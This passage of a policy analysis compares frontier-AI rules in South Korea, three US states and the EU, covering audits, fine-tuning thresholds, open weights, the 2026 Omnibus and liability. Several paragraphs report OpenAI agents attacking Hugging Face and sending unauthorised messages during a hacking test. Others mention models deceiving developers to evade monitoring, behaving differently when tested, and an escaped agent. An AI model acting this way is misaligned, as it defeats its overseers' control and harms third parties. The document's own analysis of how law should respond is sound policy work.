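South Korea may belong on the list, though the evidence conflicts. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the draft decree defined "high-performance" AI as systems with at least 10^26 operations of training compute. Their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report on what they have done. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed and must be a mistake.

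Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry planned to finalise the decree largely as drafted and to suspend fines at first. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a signed text without the drafted safety provisions. On the day the law took effect, Jie (2026) still listed safety duties for high-performance AI among its three areas in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Both accounts can be right if the duties are in the Act and the 10^26 threshold was only in the draft decree, so it is uncertain whether South Korea has adopted that threshold. Its rules also apply to "operators" of AI *systems*, who may not be the companies that trained the models.

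### Internal use and the Hugging Face test

The state laws are much clearer than the AI Act about models that are not for sale. A company comes under SB 53 when it starts training, whether or not it ever sells the model. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. In New York, the regulator has to agree to a different schedule. Pistillo had to argue from a recital to reach the same result in the EU.

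Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries do not include the underlying test data. They add that the developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". They also note that California has no register of the developers it regulates. New York has one, and large developers must renew their entry every two years.

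The attack on Hugging Face shows that such coverage may achieve little. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, and OpenAI is a large developer. If the internal prototype took more than 10^26 operations to train, California's law applied to it, whether or not it had been placed on the market. Yet OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack as a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has suggested that the damage came near the $1 billion threshold.

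The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents communicated without permission during a test of their hacking skills, which was not designed to provoke deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the provision applies. But unauthorised messages are not necessarily deceptive. The EU's definition is easier to meet, because the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches with no minimum damage, but it is doubtful whether the Act applied to the prototype at all.

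The shorter, 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois are less strict than they look, because most incidents so far would not have to be reported.

### Audits of compliance and tests of models

In all four regimes, the company writes its own safety plan. California requires the company to publish the plan, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that similar disclosures under the AI Act go to the regulators. Journalists can therefore compare a company's conduct with its published Californian plan, while the AI Office can read test results that neither journalists nor California receive.

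In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent outside auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a move from self-reporting to verification. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

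An Illinois auditor has to check whether the company complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* makes this sound like a test of the models. In the Heron example, the company had promised not to release the model if it succeeded in half of its attempts at a difficult cyberattack. The auditor could find out whether the company had run the test and respected the limit, but the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or say whether 50% was a sensible limit. The Code's outside evaluators do test the model, but they don't have to check whether the company followed its own procedures all year.

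A company could pass either check and fail the other. A careful developer with a bad limit would satisfy the Illinois auditor, and a careless developer's model might still pass the evaluators' tests. Requiring both checks would make sense, but none of the four regimes clearly does so.

New York also considered requiring outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers dropped them from the final Act, along with whistleblower protections. Illinois passed its audit requirement with support from both parties a few months later, so even states that copy each other's definitions still differ on whether to require outside audits.

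### Regulating the model or the company

The AI Act's strictest duties depend on the model, regardless of the company's size, while under the US state laws they depend on both the model and the company.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further, proposing that a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, should trigger frontier rules. They argued partly that compute thresholds for single models have weaknesses, and partly that regulators should look at the company because much of the danger depends on how it behaves. Two developers could train the same model, but one might protect the parameters well and watch its internal agents closely while the other did neither.

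This approach would handle some of the earlier cases well. It would cover both the student model from the compute section and a prototype that its developer never meant to sell, if a big spender had trained them. Outsiders can also check a company's spending more easily than its training compute, because accountants already examine the spending.

Spending would be a better trigger than the states' revenue test. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for its own research. California would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of its internal risks. The EU's Act might not cover it at all because it would have placed nothing on the market, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

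The main objection to an entity-based rule is that a company that spends little can still make a dangerous model. SB 53 has the same gap. California's legislators found in that law that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state might then need another law. A company could also try to split its spending among several firms to avoid the rule, which is presumably why the states count affiliates together. A rich company whose models are all harmless would have to write safety plans for no benefit, unless the rule excused it.

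These objections are convincing against a rule based *only* on the company, but less convincing against one where either compute or spending could put a company in the class. A small company with a very large model would then still have duties, and so would a large company with many efficient models.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But it can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act.

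### How duties move when someone modifies a model

Frontier models are usually modified between their first training run and their release to the public. Other companies fine-tune them, so the law has to define when someone other than the original developer becomes responsible for a modified model.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's abilities or risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee.

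For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a third is 10^25. If a company doesn't know the original figure for a systemic-risk model and can't estimate it, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

| What the company spends on modifying the model | Does it know the original compute? | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Yes or no | No |
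| 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | No, and it cannot estimate it | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes or no | Yes |

The middle rows differ only in whether the company knows the figure. This is odd, because a model is no more dangerous when the company doesn't know it, but the rule gives modifiers a reason to ask for it.

Because the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The new provider must therefore notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties. Its baseline duties, such as documentation and the copyright policy, cover only its own changes and the data it used for them.

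The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large at present. The software firm in the recruitment example might use 10^21 operations to teach a model about CVs, which is 10,000 times below the limit. It is sensible for that firm to fall below the limit, but removing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests may also take very little compute. The guidelines could still cover such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. Teichmann still calls for guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, and a court need not accept the Commission's figure.

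California and New York have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Courts there would probably treat a company as a frontier developer if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model, although the calculation also includes the original training run when the developer builds on an earlier model. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to modify a model that originally took 9 × 10^26 would be a frontier developer in California but normally not a provider in the EU, where the limit for that model is 3 × 10^26.

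Duties can also pass to another firm without any modification of the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model on the EU market, but a firm in Lyon builds a product on the model and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm might then owe an assessment of systemic risks for a model whose training it never saw. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026), makes a similar complaint about users who become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding or changing it. It sees "a degree of legal fiction" here because many of a provider's duties presuppose knowledge or control of the system. The Commission's rule does discourage firms in the EU from using models whose developers have refused to comply, which is probably its main value.

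### Models with open weights

The difficulty is greatest when a developer publishes the weights, because it can no longer see who modifies the model or stop them. Teichmann attributes the EU's lighter documentation duties for open models to this loss of control. If a model is dangerous, however, the loss of control also supports stricter duties before release, since that is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. The AI Act accordingly withdraws the exemptions from systemic-risk models.

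The state laws contain no exemption for open weights. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because "deploy" includes making the model available for others to modify or copy, so the developer must publish a transparency report. But two provisions have little effect once everyone may download the weights. One requires a framework to describe how the developer protects *unreleased* weights, and the other makes unauthorised access to weights a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury.

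None of the four regimes deals well with a copy of a model that a third party modifies cheaply. The third party has usually spent too little to count as a provider or frontier developer, and the original developer no longer controls the copy. In the EU, the original developer must at least plan for such people when it tests a model under the Code. New York's Act lets a developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

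### ChatGPT as a model and as a service

Some of the apparent disagreement about who should carry the strictest duties comes from confusing models with services. ChatGPT is a service that OpenAI builds on its own models and offers to the public. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply to different parts of it.

Under the AI Act, OpenAI has duties as the provider of the model. If the model could help someone make a nerve agent, OpenAI has to deal with that danger wherever the model is used, including in another company's chatbot. OpenAI also has the Act's transparency duties for its own chatbot.

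The Digital Services Act regulates the services people in the EU use, and it covers ChatGPT because of its web search. The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess how their services could harm, for example, elections or children, and pay for an independent audit. The EU therefore already requires outside audits like those Illinois has just introduced, but for very large services.

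Suppose ChatGPT's search function starts sending voters to the wrong polling stations because OpenAI has changed how the function selects websites. The model's parameters haven't changed, so a new test of the model might not reveal the problem, which is in the service. A software firm that uses the same model to rank job applicants has its own duties for the hiring tool, but none of OpenAI's duties for the search function.

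The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a model is part of a designated service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that manages risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to also fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A model helping someone make a nerve agent would very likely be such a risk.

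### Whether the rules should bind at all

France, Germany and Italy lost their argument for self-regulation in 2023, but the idea has returned in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's news report *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

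Meta signed this document but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is also voluntary but has enforceable duties behind it. Enforcement may explain the difference, since a company can accept outside auditors in principle and still object to a regulator who can punish it for not having them. The two documents also differ in content, so Meta may have had other reasons.

The accord could not easily replace the Illinois law. Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but that document must require independent audits and set standards for incident reports about as strict as the state's own. A company can drop its commitment to the accord at any time, so the accord does not require audits in any ordinary sense.

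### Is there a consensus?

Laws are a poor guide to what people agree on, because they also reflect lobbying, copying from other laws and lawmakers' wish to finish before an election. Surveys measure this more directly, although the best-known ones cover a slightly different question.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. However, the researchers chose the experts themselves, and nearly half did not reply. The statements were also about good practice, not law, so an expert who thinks a laboratory should hire an auditor might still oppose a law that requires it.

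Gallup (2025) surveyed just over 3,000 American adults and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This is decent evidence that the American public doesn't want to leave safety to the companies. It doesn't show whether people would put the burden on the developer, the software firm or the employer, and very few respondents can have had a view on the threshold of 10^26 operations.

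The EU and three US states, two of which largely copied the third, agree that if a frontier model might help to kill large numbers of people, its developer should have the main duty to prevent that. They still disagree about how large a developer must be for the law to apply, who should check its work and which harms count. By July 2026, the other 47 states had passed no comparable law.

The agreement also does not cover the strictest duties for AI in general. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected job applicant in the EU will depend mainly on the software firm's duties for protection, while the three state laws offer such an applicant none.

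## The 2026 amendment of the Act and the routes to further rules

The software firm's duties, which would protect a rejected job applicant in the EU, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus entered into force six days before that date and postponed them by 16 months. It also banned some image generators and gave the AI Office more power. This is the first time the EU has amended its AI law, so it is the best available test of the expectation that AI regulation only grows.

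### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026). It was part of a wider campaign to make EU law less burdensome for companies. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence.

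Delays in setting up the standards and authorities were also a practical reason to amend the AI rules. The software firm would have had to show that its recruitment tool was accurate enough before anyone had agreed how to measure accuracy.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of product laws that brings lifts, toys and medical devices under the high-risk rules. They reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

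Parliament and the governments changed the proposal. The title of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists two laws to be amended, but the final version amends three. The third is the EU's law on machinery, which probably explains some of the trouble over Annex I. Parliament and the governments also added the ban on sexual images, following a scandal over sexualised images of real people produced by xAI's chatbot, Grok. The scandal broke after the Commission had published its draft. The legislators were stricter than the Commission on the deadline for existing image and text generators to mark their output. The Commission had proposed February 2027, Mondaq notes, and the final deadline is December 2026.

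### What the Omnibus changed

The table sorts the main changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text.

| Kind of change | What changed |
|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk rules: 16 months later for listed uses such as hiring, 12 months later for regulated products |
| Delayed | Marking of artificial content: four more months for generators already on the market |
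| Softened | AI literacy: companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Softened | "Safety component": no longer includes features that only add convenience or efficiency |
| Softened | Machinery: the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly |
| Softened | Companies just above the EU's size limit for small firms: simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |
| Added | A ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
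| Added | Fines for companies that don't give the provider of a high-risk system the help they owe it |
| Moved | Supervision of some AI systems: from national authorities to the AI Office |

In practice, the delay extends beyond the official dates, because the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market also covers later copies. The software firm could sell its recruitment tool to one employer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2028 without making it comply. Software rarely stays the same for long, so most companies will eventually lose the exemption, but it gives them a reason to launch early and avoid large improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

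The Commission still has to complete some of the softening. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping requirements. By August 2028, it must also write requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery law. The legislators insist that protection must not fall. If the Commission does this carefully, a maker of industrial robots will deal with one law instead of two and its workers will be no worse off, but nobody can check that until the new rules are written.

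The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It extends the rules because it also covers providers who never wanted their systems to produce such material. Users break it only if they use a system in order to make such material.

The changes in supervision are harder to classify. The AI Office's new responsibility covers systems that companies build on their own models or on models from another company in the same group. It excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. According to Legal 500, the Office may also inspect companies' premises and impose repeated penalty payments. If a national authority suspects a breach by one of these companies, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

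These changes give companies no new duties, but companies may take their existing duties more seriously when a better-equipped authority enforces them. The Office's ability to do so depends on having enough staff. Under the Omnibus, the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of posts still depends on the EU budget.

### What stayed the same for systemic-risk models

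The Omnibus did not change the duties of systemic-risk providers. None of its numbered changes amends Articles 51 to 55, or the articles on fines and on the Commission's powers over these providers. The company in the Heron example therefore has the same duties as before.

One small change is that the Commission can no longer approve the Code of Practice in an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The legislators removed this option because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission had never used it, and it is unclear what general validity would have meant for a company like Meta that refused to sign.

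The legislators' silence about frontier models is weak evidence of their views on regulating them. They reached their deal only a month after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, and the Council adopted the text two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The proposal was also about delayed standards, which made it an unlikely place for new rules on the most capable models.

### Does AI regulation only grow?

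People who say that AI regulation keeps expanding can mean that the law covers more systems, that duties are getting stricter, or that there are more laws, and the evidence differs for each claim.

The Omnibus mostly narrowed the Act's coverage. It removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and fewer components now count as safety components. It did, however, bring image generators without safeguards under the ban. Coverage of frontier models grows without new legislation because the compute threshold has stayed the same while training runs have become larger.

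The 2026 amendment reduced the duties of most companies, such as employers whose staff use AI, but increased them for a few, such as the makers of image generators.

The number of laws is the most contested issue. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI sue for damages, because it saw no prospect of agreement. In September 2026 its leaders were still undecided about stricter rules for AI. But members of the European Parliament have proposed new liability provisions, and three US states have passed frontier laws. Italy has created criminal penalties for some misuses of AI, such as spreading a harmful deepfake without the person's consent. The Omnibus notes that member states might impose penalties like these for breaches of the bans, and restates that they must not punish the same conduct twice. Uuk also reports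 that in November the AI Office briefed one of its advisory bodies on an EU KIDS Act and on an action plan for cybersecurity and AI.

The amount of AI law in force has risen at every stage since February 2025, and it will rise again in 2027 and 2028. Legislators decided on that growth in 2024 and slowed it down in 2026, so a company that looks only at its current duties will see steady growth and miss the slowdown.

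Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. The advice is prudent, but the old dates were also fixed, and the legislators changed them in eight months. If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, the legislators will face the same pressure as before.

The 2026 amendment added some rules and cut back others, so AI regulation does not only grow. This is consistent with legislators adding rules after a scandal whose victims are easy to picture, and cutting back where many ordinary companies face costs, though one amendment is weak evidence for any pattern. If the pattern holds, stricter rules for frontier models are more likely to follow an incident that injures people than a warning from experts.

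### Five routes to further rules

The Commission, Parliament and the governments can change the rules for powerful models in several ways, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the marked-up text of the amended law, contains the provisions for the second and third.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
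| Guidelines | The Commission, after involving the AI Board | Months | Create duties or bind a court |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office organises the drafting, the Commission assesses the result, companies choose whether to sign | The first took about a year | Bind a company that refuses to sign |
| Common rules in an implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | No precedent | Go beyond the duties in Articles 53 and 55 |
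| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months | Change the Article 55 duties, the definitions or most of the Act's scope |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the Omnibus, over three years for the original Act | Guarantee that the result resembles the proposal |

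Even guidelines, the easiest route, can be slow. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 and had not adopted the final version by late November.

Suppose the Commission decides that every systemic-risk provider, including Meta, should have to use outside evaluators. It could say in guidelines that it considers outside evaluation part of "state of the art" testing, but Meta could disagree and go to court. A revised Code could remove the exceptions that now let some signatories do without an outside evaluator, but Meta would not sign the revised Code either.

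The third route has received little attention, although it could bind Meta without changing the statute. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may write common rules for carrying out the Article 53 and 55 duties if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate. But the Commission has already declared the present Code adequate, so it would have to explain what had changed, perhaps that models now behave differently when they detect a test. Using this route would also upset the companies that had signed in good faith. The power might be more useful as a threat during negotiations over a revised Code than as a plan.

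The Commission can use delegated acts, the usual tool for updating the Act, to change which models are in the strictest class, but not to change the duties that Article 55 places on their providers. Article 97 lists the provisions that the Commission can change or supplement this way. They include the compute threshold, the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, the documentation requirements and the list of high-risk uses, but not Article 55.

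Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. So the Commission could not move the threshold to a level that a majority in Parliament strongly disliked.

The remaining route is an amendment to the Act, which could make outside evaluation compulsory by adding one sentence. It could also cover dangerous biology models and prototypes that a company never sells, which the other routes can't reliably do. The risk is that once the Commission proposes one change, Parliament and the governments can negotiate others. The Omnibus was proposed as a simplification, and a ban was added during the negotiations. A proposal to tighten the rules for frontier models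 could similarly lose half its content, or end up with a higher compute threshold to please France and Germany. People who want stricter rules should therefore use the easier routes where these are enough.

### The review dates in Article 112

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act regularly. The Omnibus did not change it.

| Date | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The banned practices and the list of high-risk uses |
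| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, the transparency duties, and how well supervision works |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
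| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the reviews, so the reviews are now badly timed. The August 2028 review was supposed to cover two years of high-risk rules for uses such as hiring. It will now cover eight months of them, and the rules for regulated products will start on the day the review is due.

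The timetable is no better for frontier models, because none of the reviews before 2029 covers the duties of systemic-risk providers, although the review of the AI Office comes close. Article 112 also requires the Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels, but only for the banned practices, the high-risk list and the transparency duties. If training runs keep growing as they have, the models of August 2029 will be several generations ahead of those that attacked Hugging Face.

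The same article requires the Commission to propose amendments whenever they are necessary, taking account of developments in technology, so it doesn't have to wait for a scheduled review. It proposed the Omnibus long before the first major one. A fixed review date is useful mainly because it forces the Commission to publish an assessment even when it would rather not.

### Outside checks and approval in advance

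The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in 2024 that the Act would need a stricter layer for the next generation of models. It thought the existing approach, in which companies assess themselves and the AI Office steps in afterwards, would probably be enough for models like GPT-4. For more capable models, it wanted compulsory outside evaluations before development and before release. Evaluators would check whether the company could protect the model from theft and whether its plans for controlling the model were adequate for the abilities the company expected the model to have. They would also look for dangerous abilities that appeared during training.

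The Code's measures on theft and outside evaluators have since met part of this demand, though only for signatories. The measures don't require an outsider to examine a company's plans before training begins. Making such a review a legal duty would require amending the Act.

The Centre says companies cannot evaluate these risks themselves because there is no science of "safe AI" yet, but that would also prevent an outside evaluator from reliably telling whether a model is safe. Outside evaluators are more independent, so they have less reason to ignore a bad result. They can also check fairly well whether a company's security is sound, since experts have tested computer security for decades.

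The usual objection to such duties is their cost, especially for European companies. The Centre replied that OpenAI had spent $100 million on training GPT-4 and could afford the checks. That is convincing about OpenAI but less so about a European company with one model just above the threshold. However, a few American developers make most of the models above the threshold, so they would bear most of the direct cost. European software firms might be affected indirectly, through higher prices or later access to new models. They would also get better information about the models they build on, which may be why November's open letter argued that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies.

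A more demanding proposal would bar a company from training or releasing a model until an authority approves. At present, the company in the Heron example can send its report to the AI Office on the day it releases the model. Under an approval system, it would have to send the report earlier and wait for a decision. The EU already requires approval for new medicines. The AI Act has a more limited requirement, under which some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for these assessments where it supervises the system, though other bodies will carry them out on its behalf.

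Before *training*, an authority could judge only the company's security and plans, because there would be no model to test. Approval before release is more practical, but it would put great pressure on a safety unit of about 40 people. If they worked slowly, European companies would wait months for models that their competitors elsewhere already used. A quick approval might be little evidence that a model was safe, but the company could still cite it in its defence after an accident.

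The EU would also be acting alone. A developer could release its model in the United States first, which would put European defenders at the same disadvantage as in the Mythos case. The Centre had some reason to be more optimistic, because few developers want to give up the world's largest single market, but this incentive doesn't apply to prototypes that nobody plans to sell.

A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. The company would send its full report 30 days before release, and could go ahead unless the AI Office raised a serious objection. The Office would read the test results before the public could use the model, but it could not block a release by failing to respond. A revised Code could introduce this for signatories, and an amendment could extend it to everyone else.

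### Checking what companies declare

The open letter's demand that the EU verify compute figures and test results needs the least new law, because the Commission can already ask for records and rerun tests. The main obstacle is a lack of expertise. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2024 that private companies paid up to ten times as much as the AI Office for technical roles.

The Omnibus gave the Office new powers to inspect the AI *systems* it supervises, but did not change the rules for *models*. Inspectors could visit OpenAI to check whether ChatGPT tells users that they are talking to a machine, but it is much less clear that they could also examine the underlying model's training records during that visit. An amendment could extend inspections to models. This would help more than most new duties would, because the Office could then check compliance with the duties that already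 exist.

Companies can fairly object that each additional person with access to a frontier model increases the risk of theft. The Office could address much of this concern by running its tests on the companies' own computers.

### Who pays for the damage

Unlike the other proposals, liability doesn't require a regulator to notice a problem first. A developer that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to be careful even where the rules are vague.

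The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with proof, the hardest part of such a case. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. Without such rules, the hospital in Lyon would have to reconstruct what an escaped agent did from records that only the developer has.

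The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient might have a case while the hospital would not. A developer can also defend itself by showing that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which raises the problem of internal prototypes again.

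The AI Act already separates fines from damages in its rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable to anyone it harms. The same division would make sense for frontier models, so that following the Code could reduce a company's fine but not the damages it owes a victim.

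New liability rules would need a separate law, and if that law were a directive, each member state would have to write it into its own law. That could easily take four years. The main objection is again the cost to smaller European firms, which might have to insure themselves against harm caused by a model they did not train. Legislators could limit this cost by making developers liable for the dangers of their own models. No company could pay damages for a pandemic, so liability is best suited to harms like the attack on Hugging Face, which are serious but have a victim who can sue.

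### An international monitoring body

The name of Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board recalls the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that no government has to follow. If the new board worked the same way, it could collect incident reports from many countries and warn governments about a dangerous model, but it could not stop a company from releasing it.

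Even a shared record of incidents would help, because OpenAI tested its agents in one country and the next victim could be in any other. The Commission would also have learned from the record about some of the cases it instead read about in the press. The EU could join a body that keeps such a record without amending the AI Act, but it would need an international agreement, which would be of little use without the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

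Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for global rules after the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

The elections may have helped less than EU officials hope. Congress can pass a law on AI, but the president negotiates international agreements, and President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" the technology. Without American support, a board could still start with willing countries and collect reports from their companies and victims. It would miss much of what happens inside the American laboratories, though attacks that reach other countries leave evidence there.
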